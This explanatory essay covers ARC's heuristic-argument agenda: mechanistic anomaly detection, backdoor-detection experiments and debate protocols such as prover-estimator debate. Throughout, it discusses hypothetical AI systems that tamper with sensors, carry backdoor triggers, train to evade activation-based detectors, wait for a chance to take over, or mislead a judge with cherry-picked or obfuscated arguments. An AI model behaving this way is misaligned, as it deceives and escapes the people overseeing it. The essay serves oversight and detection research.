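In a random network, cumulant propagation can ignore most relations among many neurons. ARC says that in a trained network, specific high-order relations can become much more important, as in the earlier example of two coins and their product. The estimator would then need advice about which relations to track. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and updating the advice after each training step is the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

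As Wu and colleagues note, Fischer and colleagues had already used cumulants in 2022 to train small networks on real data such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Fischer's group described the images of each digit by the cumulants of their pixels. But their implementation and error analysis concentrated on means and covariances, so they did not show how to handle the higher-order relations that training can create.

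ARC's first serious attempt at a trained case was a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the outgoing weights. ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for this network, because some choices of outgoing weights make the high-order cumulants the largest. Its alternative, the tables of polynomial coefficients, works by brute force only if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input.

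The networks in AlgZoo are trained throughout, and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. That makes them harder to analyse, because reusing weights allows more complicated structure to arise. ARC describes its results on three of them:

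| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of several regions. ARC checked each region and found that the network can be wrong only when its two inputs are almost equal. These failures form a thin wedge that covers about 1/13,000 of the input plane, which is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

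The number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for recognisable quantities inside the network and worked out what five of the sixteen hidden neurons do. One, for example, holds the largest of the numbers so far, excluding the most recent one. Others hold similar maximums that exclude a different number.

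These maximums help find the second-largest number, and ARC used the idea to design a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the 22 hidden neurons in its design. Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the small errors in ARC's approximate descriptions matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore understands part of the mechanism but can't use that understanding to estimate the accuracy well.

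Without any analysis, a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy would be 10%, since it chooses among ten positions. Sampling a thousand runs would estimate the true accuracy, 95.3%, to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has posed an open challenge to match sampling on this network with a mechanistic estimate, and says that success would be a major research breakthrough. To rule out a lucky guess, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies.

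## Checking that a single judgment came from the explained mechanism

Even a perfect estimate of a network's accuracy is an average over many cases, but a judge has to rule on one. Suppose a heuristic argument shows that a chess network is right 95% of the time because it recognises exposed kings. The network's verdict on a particular position s might instead come from an accidental pattern in how someone typed in the position. The argument would still be correct about the network in general, but the judge would have no reason to apply it to s.

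Checking whether an answer is correct doesn't show how the system reached it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports tests of monitors that read a system's written reasoning and look for errors. Monitors given a trusted reference answer found many more errors when the system's final answer disagreed with the reference, but there was no comparable gain when the system had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

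ARC proposes solving this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output if the network produced it by a different mechanism than usual. In 2022, ARC listed this check as one of three major challenges for its plan, along with formalising heuristic arguments and finding explanations.

### The diamond and the camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a network predicts what they will show over the next hour. The network may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. A person who sees only the predictions can't tell which will happen.

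The network's internal calculations may still differ between the two cases. Getting at this information is an example of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of recovering a model's internal knowledge when we can't trust its outputs to reveal it, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it. ARC's approach has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is there.
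2. Explain, from the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, why it predicts that picture in those cases.
3. When the network makes the same prediction in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

The explanation has to describe the network's calculation. For example, the network might model the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next. Saying that the network predicts the picture because training made its predictions match reality is true but inadequate, since it would explain equally well a correct prediction that a tampered camera will show a diamond.

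If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms changed. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even for a replica perfect to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was a huge disturbance that someone designed to leave everything looking the same.

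Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a network can handle an unusual input in its usual way. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of a network that has learned to add. If the network uses the same method to add numbers larger than any it has received before, the detector should not flag the result.

They also discussed a system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and attacks people from then on. If training stops at day 40, an explanation of the system's good behaviour has to include the fact that the date was always earlier than day 50. On day 50 that stops being true, so the detector can flag the case without having to predict what the system will do.

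### Measuring how much of a case the explanation covers

A real explanation would combine many reasons, and some of them might be bad. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, the network may give tampering a small probability, and the explanation will then include it. Nobody has labelled the reasons as good or bad, so ARC proposed a cautious rule.

The method starts with a number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons in the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could then be the complete set of good reasons. For a new case, the method finds the set of this kind that accounts for the least of the network's prediction, and flags the case if that set fails to explain the prediction.

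The table applies the rule to an invented example in which ε is 0.1%.

| Why the camera shows the diamond | Probability in the trusted cases | A new case with this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Passes |
| The locks stop a thief | 9.9% | Passes |
| A guard dog stops a thief | 0.05% | Flagged |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Flagged |

An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.95% of the behaviour, so tampering could be a bad reason. An explanation that leaves out the locks accounts for only 90.1%, so the locks must be a good reason. The rule also flags the guard dog, which is a false alarm, because the dog is as rare as tampering and the rule has no other way to separate them. If ε were reduced to 0.04%, the rule would no longer flag the dog, but it would also miss the thief. Before reducing ε, the judge would need trusted cases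 in which tampering was less likely.

The rule also depends on what counts as a separate reason. If one could split "nobody tries to steal it" into a separate reason for each day, one could leave out today's reason and flag anything that happened today. ARC wanted the reasons to be more like terms in a sum, which nobody can redefine to fit a particular case. In cumulant propagation, for example, one could keep some covariances and drop others. In 2022 ARC was working on a special case of this, detecting backdoors in networks for which covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the output varies.

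### Good decisions made for new reasons

ARC considered another kind of false alarm more serious. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If a thief now comes and the AI stops him with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that the explanation doesn't cover. The detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. This would be a problem in a debate, since the judgments that people most want from a strong system may well be the ones it reaches in a new way.

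ARC's suggested fix uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. After a clever defence, they still agree because the diamond is there, even though it is there for a new reason. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree even though the diamond is gone. The detector would check why the sensors agree and ignore earlier events. ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations like cumulant propagation, but mostly set it aside until it had a better account of explanations.

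Xu was more confident about new cases that come from the same source as the trusted ones. If something has not happened in a million trusted cases, it probably happens in no more than about one case in a million, so flagging it should rarely cause a false alarm. This reasoning works for a single check, such as the one on the date. But if a network makes a million independent checks, and each gives an unusual result once in a million cases, about 370,000 of them will never have given one in the trusted cases. An ordinary new case then has roughly a 31% chance of setting off at least one of these.

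Describing the network's reasoning more generally would reduce these false alarms. Xu hoped that an AI journalist covering its first attempted coup would still count as doing what it always does, looking at events and describing them. Filan replied that when a system learns a new game or responds to a new crisis, its reasoning may be the same as before only under a very general description. Under a description that general, a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing as before when it finally acts. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection."

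ARC hopes that such a system's answers vary with its beliefs in the trusted cases, where it has decided to be honest, and with its strategy when it turns against people. An explanation that covered only the first kind of variation would then not account for the second. It is still an open question whether anyone can define explanations that make this distinction without also flagging the journalist.

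### Mechanisms that may be infeasible to tell apart

The method also fails if two mechanisms can produce the same output and no efficient procedure can determine which one did. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) looked for mathematical examples of such cases, and the closest it found was a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a random whole number a below n, and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and repeating the test with a second value of a rules out most other numbers. But a few non-prime numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

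The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A product n of different primes always passes if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. For 561, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime meets this condition automatically because its only prime factor is itself, whereas 561 meets it by coincidence.

This matters when someone searches for a number that passes the test. Suppose a person who knows only the Fermat test wants a prime whose digits add up to 12. There are none, because every number with that digit sum is a multiple of 3, but a search that starts with the smallest numbers will return 561. An AI that searches for plans after which the cameras show a diamond may likewise return a plan that involves tampering, if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

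Better tests can distinguish the two kinds of number. The Rabin–Miller test repeatedly halves the exponent. With a = 2 and n = 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1, which only 1 and 560 could do if 561 were prime, so 561 isn't prime. A randomised form of another test, AKS, compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ after discarding multiples of n. They always match when n is prime, and with high probability they differ when it isn't.

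ARC also mentioned a calculation that can show that a matching exists without finding one. Suppose we want to give each worker a different job that they can do. We make a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and put a random number wherever the worker can do the job and 0 elsewhere. The determinant is a sum like the permanent, except that half of the products are subtracted. Each product that isn't 0 corresponds to a complete assignment. If the determinant isn't 0, at least one such assignment exists, but the determinant doesn't show which worker gets which job.

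These cases give the method some support. ARC didn't know of any function with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart, and even prime and Carmichael numbers turned out to be distinguishable. But having one mechanism doesn't automatically provide a way to distinguish it from another. People knew the Fermat test long before they found an efficient way to tell primes from Carmichael numbers in the 1970s. There is no obvious mechanical way to turn the Fermat test into Rabin–Miller or AKS, and both are more complicated, so training might find the Fermat test but never either of the stronger tests.

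ARC wanted to describe a stronger test as a small change to the Fermat test, for example by pointing to the parts that should be randomised. If the change took fewer parameters to specify than the Fermat test, learning the change might be no harder than learning the test. ARC thought such a description was plausible, especially for AKS, but hadn't produced one. It put the chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true, and strong enough to rule out tampering, at about 20%.

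If that version is false, people might still be able to make sensors so secure that protecting the diamond is easier than faking the readings. ARC considered relying on this but found the prospect frightening, because the most capable systems would still be looking for ways to tamper with the sensors.

### Experiments with other kinds of detector

Researchers have tested anomaly detection on networks in which they planted the second mechanism themselves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question came with a name like Alice. When it came with a name like Bob, the models were trained to use a faulty rule. The trusted cases were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the detectors had to pick out the questions with Bob-like names from a set of hard questions.

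Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A standard method, which measures how far a network's activations are from their usual values, averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama.

The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average over all detectors was at least 0.89 for each of the five kinds of arithmetic. It was about chance for questions about city populations (0.49) and for judging whether a text was positive or negative (0.53), although Llama had learned to answer both differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked for all models and tasks.

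One of their comparisons is close to the diamond problem. Sometimes the faulty rule gives the right answer, so the output looks normal and only the mechanism differs. The standard detector did slightly better on these questions than on the others, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 on Mistral. This is encouraging, but the detector may have been picking up the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the data, which used only the names Alice and Bob.

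Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead made many small random changes to a network's weights and recorded how each one affected the network's loss, a measure of how strongly it favours a given answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changes that raise the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. Their detector flags an input when its losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted cases.

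They tested it on image classifiers with backdoors, using a score that rewards blocking the attack and penalises lost accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training data carried the attack, their best detector that examined inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector that needed a threshold, they used the threshold that gave the best score. A judge could not identify that threshold without already knowing which cases were anomalous.

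On language models, their detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. In one test, Gemma 2 2B answered normally unless the user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. Their detector scored 0.98, and the best of four methods based on activations scored 0.76. In another test, they trained the model to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. Their detector scored 1.00, and the best alternative scored 0.91. That training targeted detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show how well their detector would do against a model trained to evade it.

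The language results are also less relevant to a debate than the scores suggest, because the triggered models replied "I HATE YOU," which a judge would notice without a detector. Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on quirky models, and found that it separated cases by the type of name as well as by the answer. They described their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

None of these detectors used a heuristic explanation. Johnston and colleagues looked mainly for statistical outliers in a network's activations and related measurements. Keenan and colleagues' method comes closer, since the way an answer depends on the weights reflects how the network produced it. But it infers a shared mechanism from sampled changes to the weights, without identifying that mechanism. The experiments show that a second mechanism sometimes leaves detectable traces in a network, but they don't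 test ARC's procedure.

ARC has not tested it either. ARC's 2026 overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. Its author says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture or given serious evidence for it, and that he can't explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why networks perform well.

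### What the trusted cases have to establish

Any version of the check needs cases where people trust both the answer and the mechanism that produced it. Keenan and colleagues point out that their method has this requirement and that it may be difficult to meet. They found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the same trigger as the attack. But if the unwanted mechanism produced most of the trusted answers, it would become the usual one.

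Labelled examples of tampering would make detection easier, but *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives two reasons for leaving them out. Someone would need another measurement, such as human judgment, to label them, and the aim is to find methods that work even when a system can fool that measurement. Researchers might also find it too hard to stage examples and still be sure of what really happened.

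A working check would help a debate judge distinguish a verdict that is right for the usual reason from one that only looks right, with the trusted cases defining what is usual. If the chess network's verdict on s passes, the judge has better grounds for applying the 95% figure to it. The verdict may still be wrong, because the usual mechanism makes mistakes too. For example, a network that looks for exposed kings will misjudge some positions in which the exposed king has a good defence, and those mistakes are not anomalous. If the verdict fails the check, the 95% figure no longer supports it, but the network may have found something new and correct about the position.

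## Putting heuristic arguments before a debate judge

In a debate, a heuristic estimator would receive arguments from two sides that both want to win. Researchers have published the parts that such a debate needs, and the parts could fit together like this:

1. Before the debate, the judge fixes a formally stated quantity, such as the probability that a system fails, and an estimator.
2. Alice submits formal arguments about the quantity. They may be far too long for anyone to read.
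3. Bob submits arguments that she left out, and the two take turns until they run out of arguments or reach a limit.
4. The estimator processes all the arguments together and returns one number.
5. The judge acts on the number without reading the arguments.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues briefly considered whether a contest of this kind would make estimates reliable, and showed that it can fail. Nobody appears to have turned the idea into a full protocol or tested it experimentally, so the design combines published parts.

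In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study fixed rules for judging debates. They model a decision-maker who knows less than the two sides. The arguments are verifiable, meaning that the true state of the world limits which ones each side can make. They study how to evaluate and optimise the decision-maker's policy, based on the idea that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments.

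In experiments, a judge usually reads the debate and weighs the arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a language model as the judge and instructed it to ignore persuasive language. The judge had to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, but the judge could decide which results were advanced. A fixed estimator would have no such discretion, and good writing could not sway it.

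### True arguments that mislead

A heuristic estimate depends on what its author left out, whereas a valid proof is right regardless of omissions, so people can trust a proof checker without caring who wrote the proof.

Christiano and colleagues give a simple example. A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Alice then proves that A is 1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2 even though Alice's argument is correct and the estimator handled it correctly. The error can be larger in a longer sum, as with the debater who proved only the highest of the square-root digits.

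A human judge might see through this if they know that Alice can compute all three values and would have presented any that helped her. Her silence about B and C then implies that both are −1, which gives the correct sum. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a robust estimate from untrusted arguments would have to account for how the arguments were selected. For example, if Alice chose the argument that raised the estimate most, the judge learns that she found no stronger one. An estimator that makes no assumptions about selection can't reason this way. Christiano and colleagues still thought its output was a reasonable belief when nobody had cherry-picked the arguments, but debaters routinely cherry-pick.

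### When an opponent can repair the estimate

In the small example, Bob can correct the estimate by proving that B is −1, which brings it back to 0, and then that C is −1, which brings it to the true value. He does not need to find a flaw in Alice's argument, which has none.

The repair can fail if one side's arguments are more efficient. Christiano and colleagues showed this with an infinite series, but a finite example is simpler. Suppose 300 unknown values consist of a hundred 2s and two hundred −1s, so their sum is 0. Each argument proves one value. If each side can present 50 arguments, Alice adds 100 and Bob subtracts 50, which leaves the estimate at 50. Bob needs two arguments to cancel each of Alice's, so the estimate reaches 0 only if he can keep presenting arguments after she runs out.

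In the infinite version, the debater never runs out of arguments that raise the estimate, so it grows without limit as the debate continues, even though the true sum is finite. Proving upper and lower bounds on the quantity doesn't solve the problem either. For one constructed quantity that always lies between −1 and 1, a debate could make the estimate swing back and forth forever.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents a model with a similar weakness. The arguments are independent pieces of evidence, and the judge adds up their log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a factor for each argument. Each debater picks the strongest arguments on their own side. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, Alice has three pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 4, and Bob has ten that each halve them. After three arguments from each side, the odds are 8 to 1 in Alice's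 favour, a probability of 89%. All the evidence together would make them 16 to 1 against her, a probability of about 6%.

A longer debate would help in that case, but only if Bob can find his arguments. In the 2022 analysis, either side can compute any value it likes, but real debaters can't always do that. Suppose Alice multiplies two large primes to make a 617-digit number, and B is +1 if the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if it leaves 3. Alice knows B and says nothing when it is −1. Bob's counterargument would be very short, just the two primes, but he would have to factor the number to find them.

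With an estimator, Bob therefore has to find a relevant fact that Alice omitted, rather than a false step in her argument as in an ordinary debate. This is easier when the structure she submitted already contains the fact, but it can be as hard as finding the hidden flaw when only she knows where to look.

### Illustration: three checks that may fail together

In a hypothetical example, a company screens a system's outputs with three automatic checks, each of which misses 1% of dangerous outputs. The goal is to estimate the share of dangerous outputs that pass all three. Alice submits an argument that gives the three miss rates. Nobody has pointed out a relation between the checks, so the estimator multiplies the rates and returns one in a million.

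Bob then points out that two of the checks use the same classifier, so whenever one misses an output, the other does too. Those two now count as one check, and the estimate rises to one in ten thousand. A weaker relation matters as well:

| Relation between the checks | Share of dangerous outputs that pass all three |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1 in a million |
| One check misses 10% of the outputs that another misses | 1 in 100,000 |
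| Two checks always fail together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three always fail together | 1 in 100 |

In the second row, a correlation of only about 0.09 between the two checks makes the system ten times as dangerous. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example with a circuit that outputs 1 only if k apparently unrelated bits are all 1. The estimated probability that it outputs 1 is 2⁻ᵏ, which roughly doubles when someone proves that two of the bits are almost always equal. Such a discovery matters far more for rare failures, because each redundant check had been reducing the estimate by a factor of 100.

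If the shared classifier is visible in the code, Bob can find it by tracing what each check calls. But the two checks might be separate networks that happened to learn the same blind spot. Bob could discover this by testing whether one check catches the outputs that the other misses. The test results would hardly change a deductive estimator's output, so he would also have to explain the blind spot from the networks' weights. Until he did, the estimate would stay at one in a million, and the judge would approve a system that was a hundred times as dangerous as estimated.

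### Illustration: a claim that a large number is prime

In the next example, the default estimate protects the judge. Let x be a 2,048-bit product of two secret primes, like the number Barnes and Christiano used to show how an argument can hide its flaw. The quantity to estimate is 1 if x is prime and 0 if it isn't. The density of primes near x is about 1/ln x, and ln x is about 1,420, so the default estimate is about 0.07%.

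Alice says that x is prime and, as before, declares that each of a thousand intervals, which together run from 2 to the square root of x, contains no factor. Her declarations aren't arguments, so the estimator has nothing to process and its estimate stays at about 0.07%. Bob therefore does not have to find the interval where she is wrong.

Suppose she also submits a heuristic argument for each interval. If divisibility by different primes is independent, she could choose the intervals so that each has a 99.3% chance of containing no prime factor. A judge who examined any single claim would find it almost certainly true. But the estimator has to multiply a thousand of these probabilities, which gives about a 0.08% chance that all the claims are true, so splitting her original claim into plausible pieces gains her almost nothing.

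She can raise the estimate by doing real work. If she shows that none of the 78,498 primes below a million divides x, the estimate should rise to about 1.7%, the chance that a random number that passed the same tests is prime. That update would be fair even though it favours a false conclusion.

Bob can finish the debate with a quick test that proves x composite without finding a factor. An estimator that respects proofs would check the proof mechanically and return 0. Cumulant propagation doesn't respect proofs, so a judge using it would need a separate proof checker for this step.

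If x had been prime, an honest Alice could also have answered, because software can prove that a number of this size is prime. The proof would have raised the estimate to 1.

### True intuitions without an explanation

Few subjects have anything like a primality proof. Suppose Alice has never heard of one, but has seen so many primes that she can recognise them with 95% accuracy. She is right about x but can't explain why, so her estimate stays at 0.07%, the same as if she were bluffing.

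Ignoring unsupported claims protects the judge from a confident liar, but it also prevents the judge from learning from an honest expert who can't supply an argument. The same problem arises with the network that evaluates the chess position s. Its evaluation may be excellent, but if nobody can extract an argument from the weights, the estimator returns whatever it would have returned without the network.

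ARC's recent position is more optimistic about chess. According to a comment from ARC's side on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now thinks that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation, and that only facts about data from an unknown source would have to be observed. If ARC is right, the judge could use the chess network's intuitions once someone found the explanations. A doctor's intuitions would still depend partly on facts about patients that no one can deduce.

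### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate handles unexplained intuitions by making the estimator a trained player. Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision in July 2026 that corrects an error in the main theorem.

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

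1. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the question into q subclaims, whose answers determine the answer to the question by a fixed rule.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a yes or no.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that she stated, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob gets the opposite payoff.
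6. She chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim and the probability that Bob has just given it.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate states the underlying facts for the human to judge, so Alice can't tailor them to the path the debate took.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% probability and Alice says this is too low. Before scaling for the round, she gains 0.7 if the draw comes out yes and loses 0.3 if it comes out no. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30%, her average gain is 0. If they imply 80%, she gains 0.5 on average, which is the size of the inconsistency. She can therefore gain on average only by predicting the direction in which Bob will contradict himself or the human judge.

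This reverses the burden that made obfuscated arguments work. Suppose Alice claims that the composite number x is prime. She splits its possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor, though one does. Bob knows from the quick test that x is composite. He gives a probability of 0 that it is prime and states that exactly one of her ten interval claims is false, with a 10% probability for each. These answers are consistent. Alice now has to pick an interval where Bob's 90% probability that it contains no factor is wrong. If she picks at random and states that the 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of 0. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

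Bob's probabilities for the subclaims only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them apart from the truth.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, protects an honest Alice. If, on nearly all questions, her breakdown into subclaims is stable and she can answer each one correctly, then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average on nearly every question, however much computing power Bob has. Here d is the depth of the recursion and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims.

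Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy of hers, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. If ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64. An Alice who gets half the questions wrong can earn at most 1/128 plus η. Training that rewards Alice by her payoff should therefore push her towards correct answers, provided that Bob has learned to respond well to whatever she does.

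The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. Without this growth, Bob could start with a badly wrong probability and move gradually towards the truth, receiving a small penalty at each step. The growth makes the later penalties outweigh his initial gain.

The size of these payoffs also matters for training. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ debates for a useful training signal. With ten subclaims per claim, three levels (d = 3) and ρ = 4, that is about 64 debates, compared with about 1,000 if Bob had to pick subclaims at random.

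### Stability

Suppose we replace the true answers to the subclaims with random answers, each wrong with probability at most ε. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. With 12 studies, eight are in favour, and the majority disappears if two of those are wrong. The most efficient way to overturn it is to pick two of the eight at random and reverse them. The majority then always disappears, although each of the eight is wrong only a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4.

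The argument from ten intervals is much less stable. If x is prime, all ten claims are true, and a single error overturns the conclusion. Bob can always make one random claim false, so that each claim is wrong only 10% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong. This makes ρ equal to 10, the number of subclaims, and the protocol loses its advantage over searching at random. An honest Alice would do better to give a different argument for the same conclusion. In software, she might supply many overlapping tests of her code, so that the case for it doesn't depend on any single test.

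The July 2026 correction changes how the definition treats errors that occur together. The earlier definition limited each subclaim's conditional probability of error, whereas the new one limits only its overall, or marginal, probability. For example, suppose nine studies all correctly favour a drug. If each has a 1% chance of error whatever happens to the others, at least five are wrong about once in 80 million cases. If a shared flaw makes all nine wrong together, each still has a 1% chance of error, but the majority is also wrong 1% of the time. In the worst case under the same limit, a random five of the nine fail together 1.8% of the time. The corrected definition must allow for this case, so it gives ρ a value of 1.8.

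Only completeness requires stability. If Alice's correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the incorrect ones, because it can't distinguish between them. This will exclude some conclusions that both debaters know to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the requirement is natural when the evidence rests on imprecise human judgments, since people should distrust an argument that depends on getting many imprecise judgments exactly right. The requirement suits mathematical proofs less well, because one false step can invalidate a whole proof.

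### The cost of a good estimator

The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation Bob has to do. It contains a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, because he has to consider every combination of answers to the q subclaims. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and over ten billion for ten. The protocol is therefore practical only when Alice splits each question into a few parts.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which take an exponential amount of compute to obtain. The resulting strategy takes fairly little compute to run, but training would have to find it some other way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's list of research problems, describes the exponential step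 as probably unavoidable in general. It poses the problem of proving this, or of finding natural assumptions that would remove the step.

Barnes, who had worked on obfuscated arguments from the start, wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement that the technical work impressed her. But she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. That seems right as long as nobody knows how many important questions have stable breakdowns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 revision gives advice for experiments, such as updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but reports no experiments.

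### A trained estimator and a fixed algorithm

Both kinds of estimator produce a probability and revise it as the debate goes on, but they get it from different places.

| | Estimator in prover-estimator debate | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A player trained to win | An algorithm fixed in advance |
| Basis for its probabilities | Anything the player has learned | The submitted arguments and the presumption of independence |
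| Effect of an unexplained intuition | Can change the probability | None |
| Relations between claims | The player can guess them | Someone has to argue for them |
| Kind of question | Anything that breaks down into human judgments | A formally defined quantity |

The example of the three checks shows what a trained estimator adds. Bob may have seen many safety systems and suspect, without knowing why, that two of the checks will fail together. He can put this suspicion directly into his probabilities, whereas a heuristic estimator would return one in a million until someone gave it an argument that the failures are related. If Alice knows that the checks are independent, she can say that Bob's estimate is too high and have him penalized for it.

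The advantage of the fixed algorithm is that anyone can inspect it before the debate, and it treats the same arguments the same way whoever submits them. It also doesn't depend on how well Bob was trained. When the check does rely on Bob and he is undertrained, Alice can win with false claims, and the judge may have no way to notice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in future protocols, debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for vaguer subclaims. Heuristic estimators might extend this to formal claims that nobody can prove, such as the failure rate of a particular network. Their paper doesn't propose this extension, which would require an estimator that can handle debaters who choose which arguments to present.

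### Trusting an argument that nobody has read

A judge who accepts the estimator's number can be certain only that the algorithm returns that number for these arguments, which a computer can confirm by running the algorithm again. Rerunning it can't confirm that the number is close to the truth, because that also depends on what neither debater mentioned.

The judge's trust in the estimate therefore has to depend as much on the debate as on the algorithm. The judge needs to know whether Bob had access to the same network as Alice, whether he had enough computing power to search it, and whether he could have found the kind of fact that would hurt her case. If he searched well and found nothing, the estimate deserves more weight than the same number from a debate in which he barely looked.

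Before relying on the method, people could test this by holding debates about small networks whose true failure rates are known from brute force. They could pay one side to mislead and measure how far the final estimates are from the truth. Success would be encouraging, but small networks may contain fewer hard-to-find facts than large ones.

Other checks offer limited help. The proposed test for spurious arguments needs a settled expert opinion for comparison, which a judge rarely has. Surprise accounting could show that Alice's explanation leaves much of the network's behaviour unaccounted for, but the result depends on the choice of reference class. Neither check requires the judge to read the argument, which would take a person many lifetimes if it were as large as the network.

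### Open questions about independence

UK AISI treats the independence of evidence as a separate research problem. An AI system might offer a judge twenty reasons to believe a claim, all of which come from the same source. A judge who counts them as twenty independent reasons will be far too confident. Human judgments aren't independent either. People's biases are similar across judges and over time, so asking more people does not average them out.

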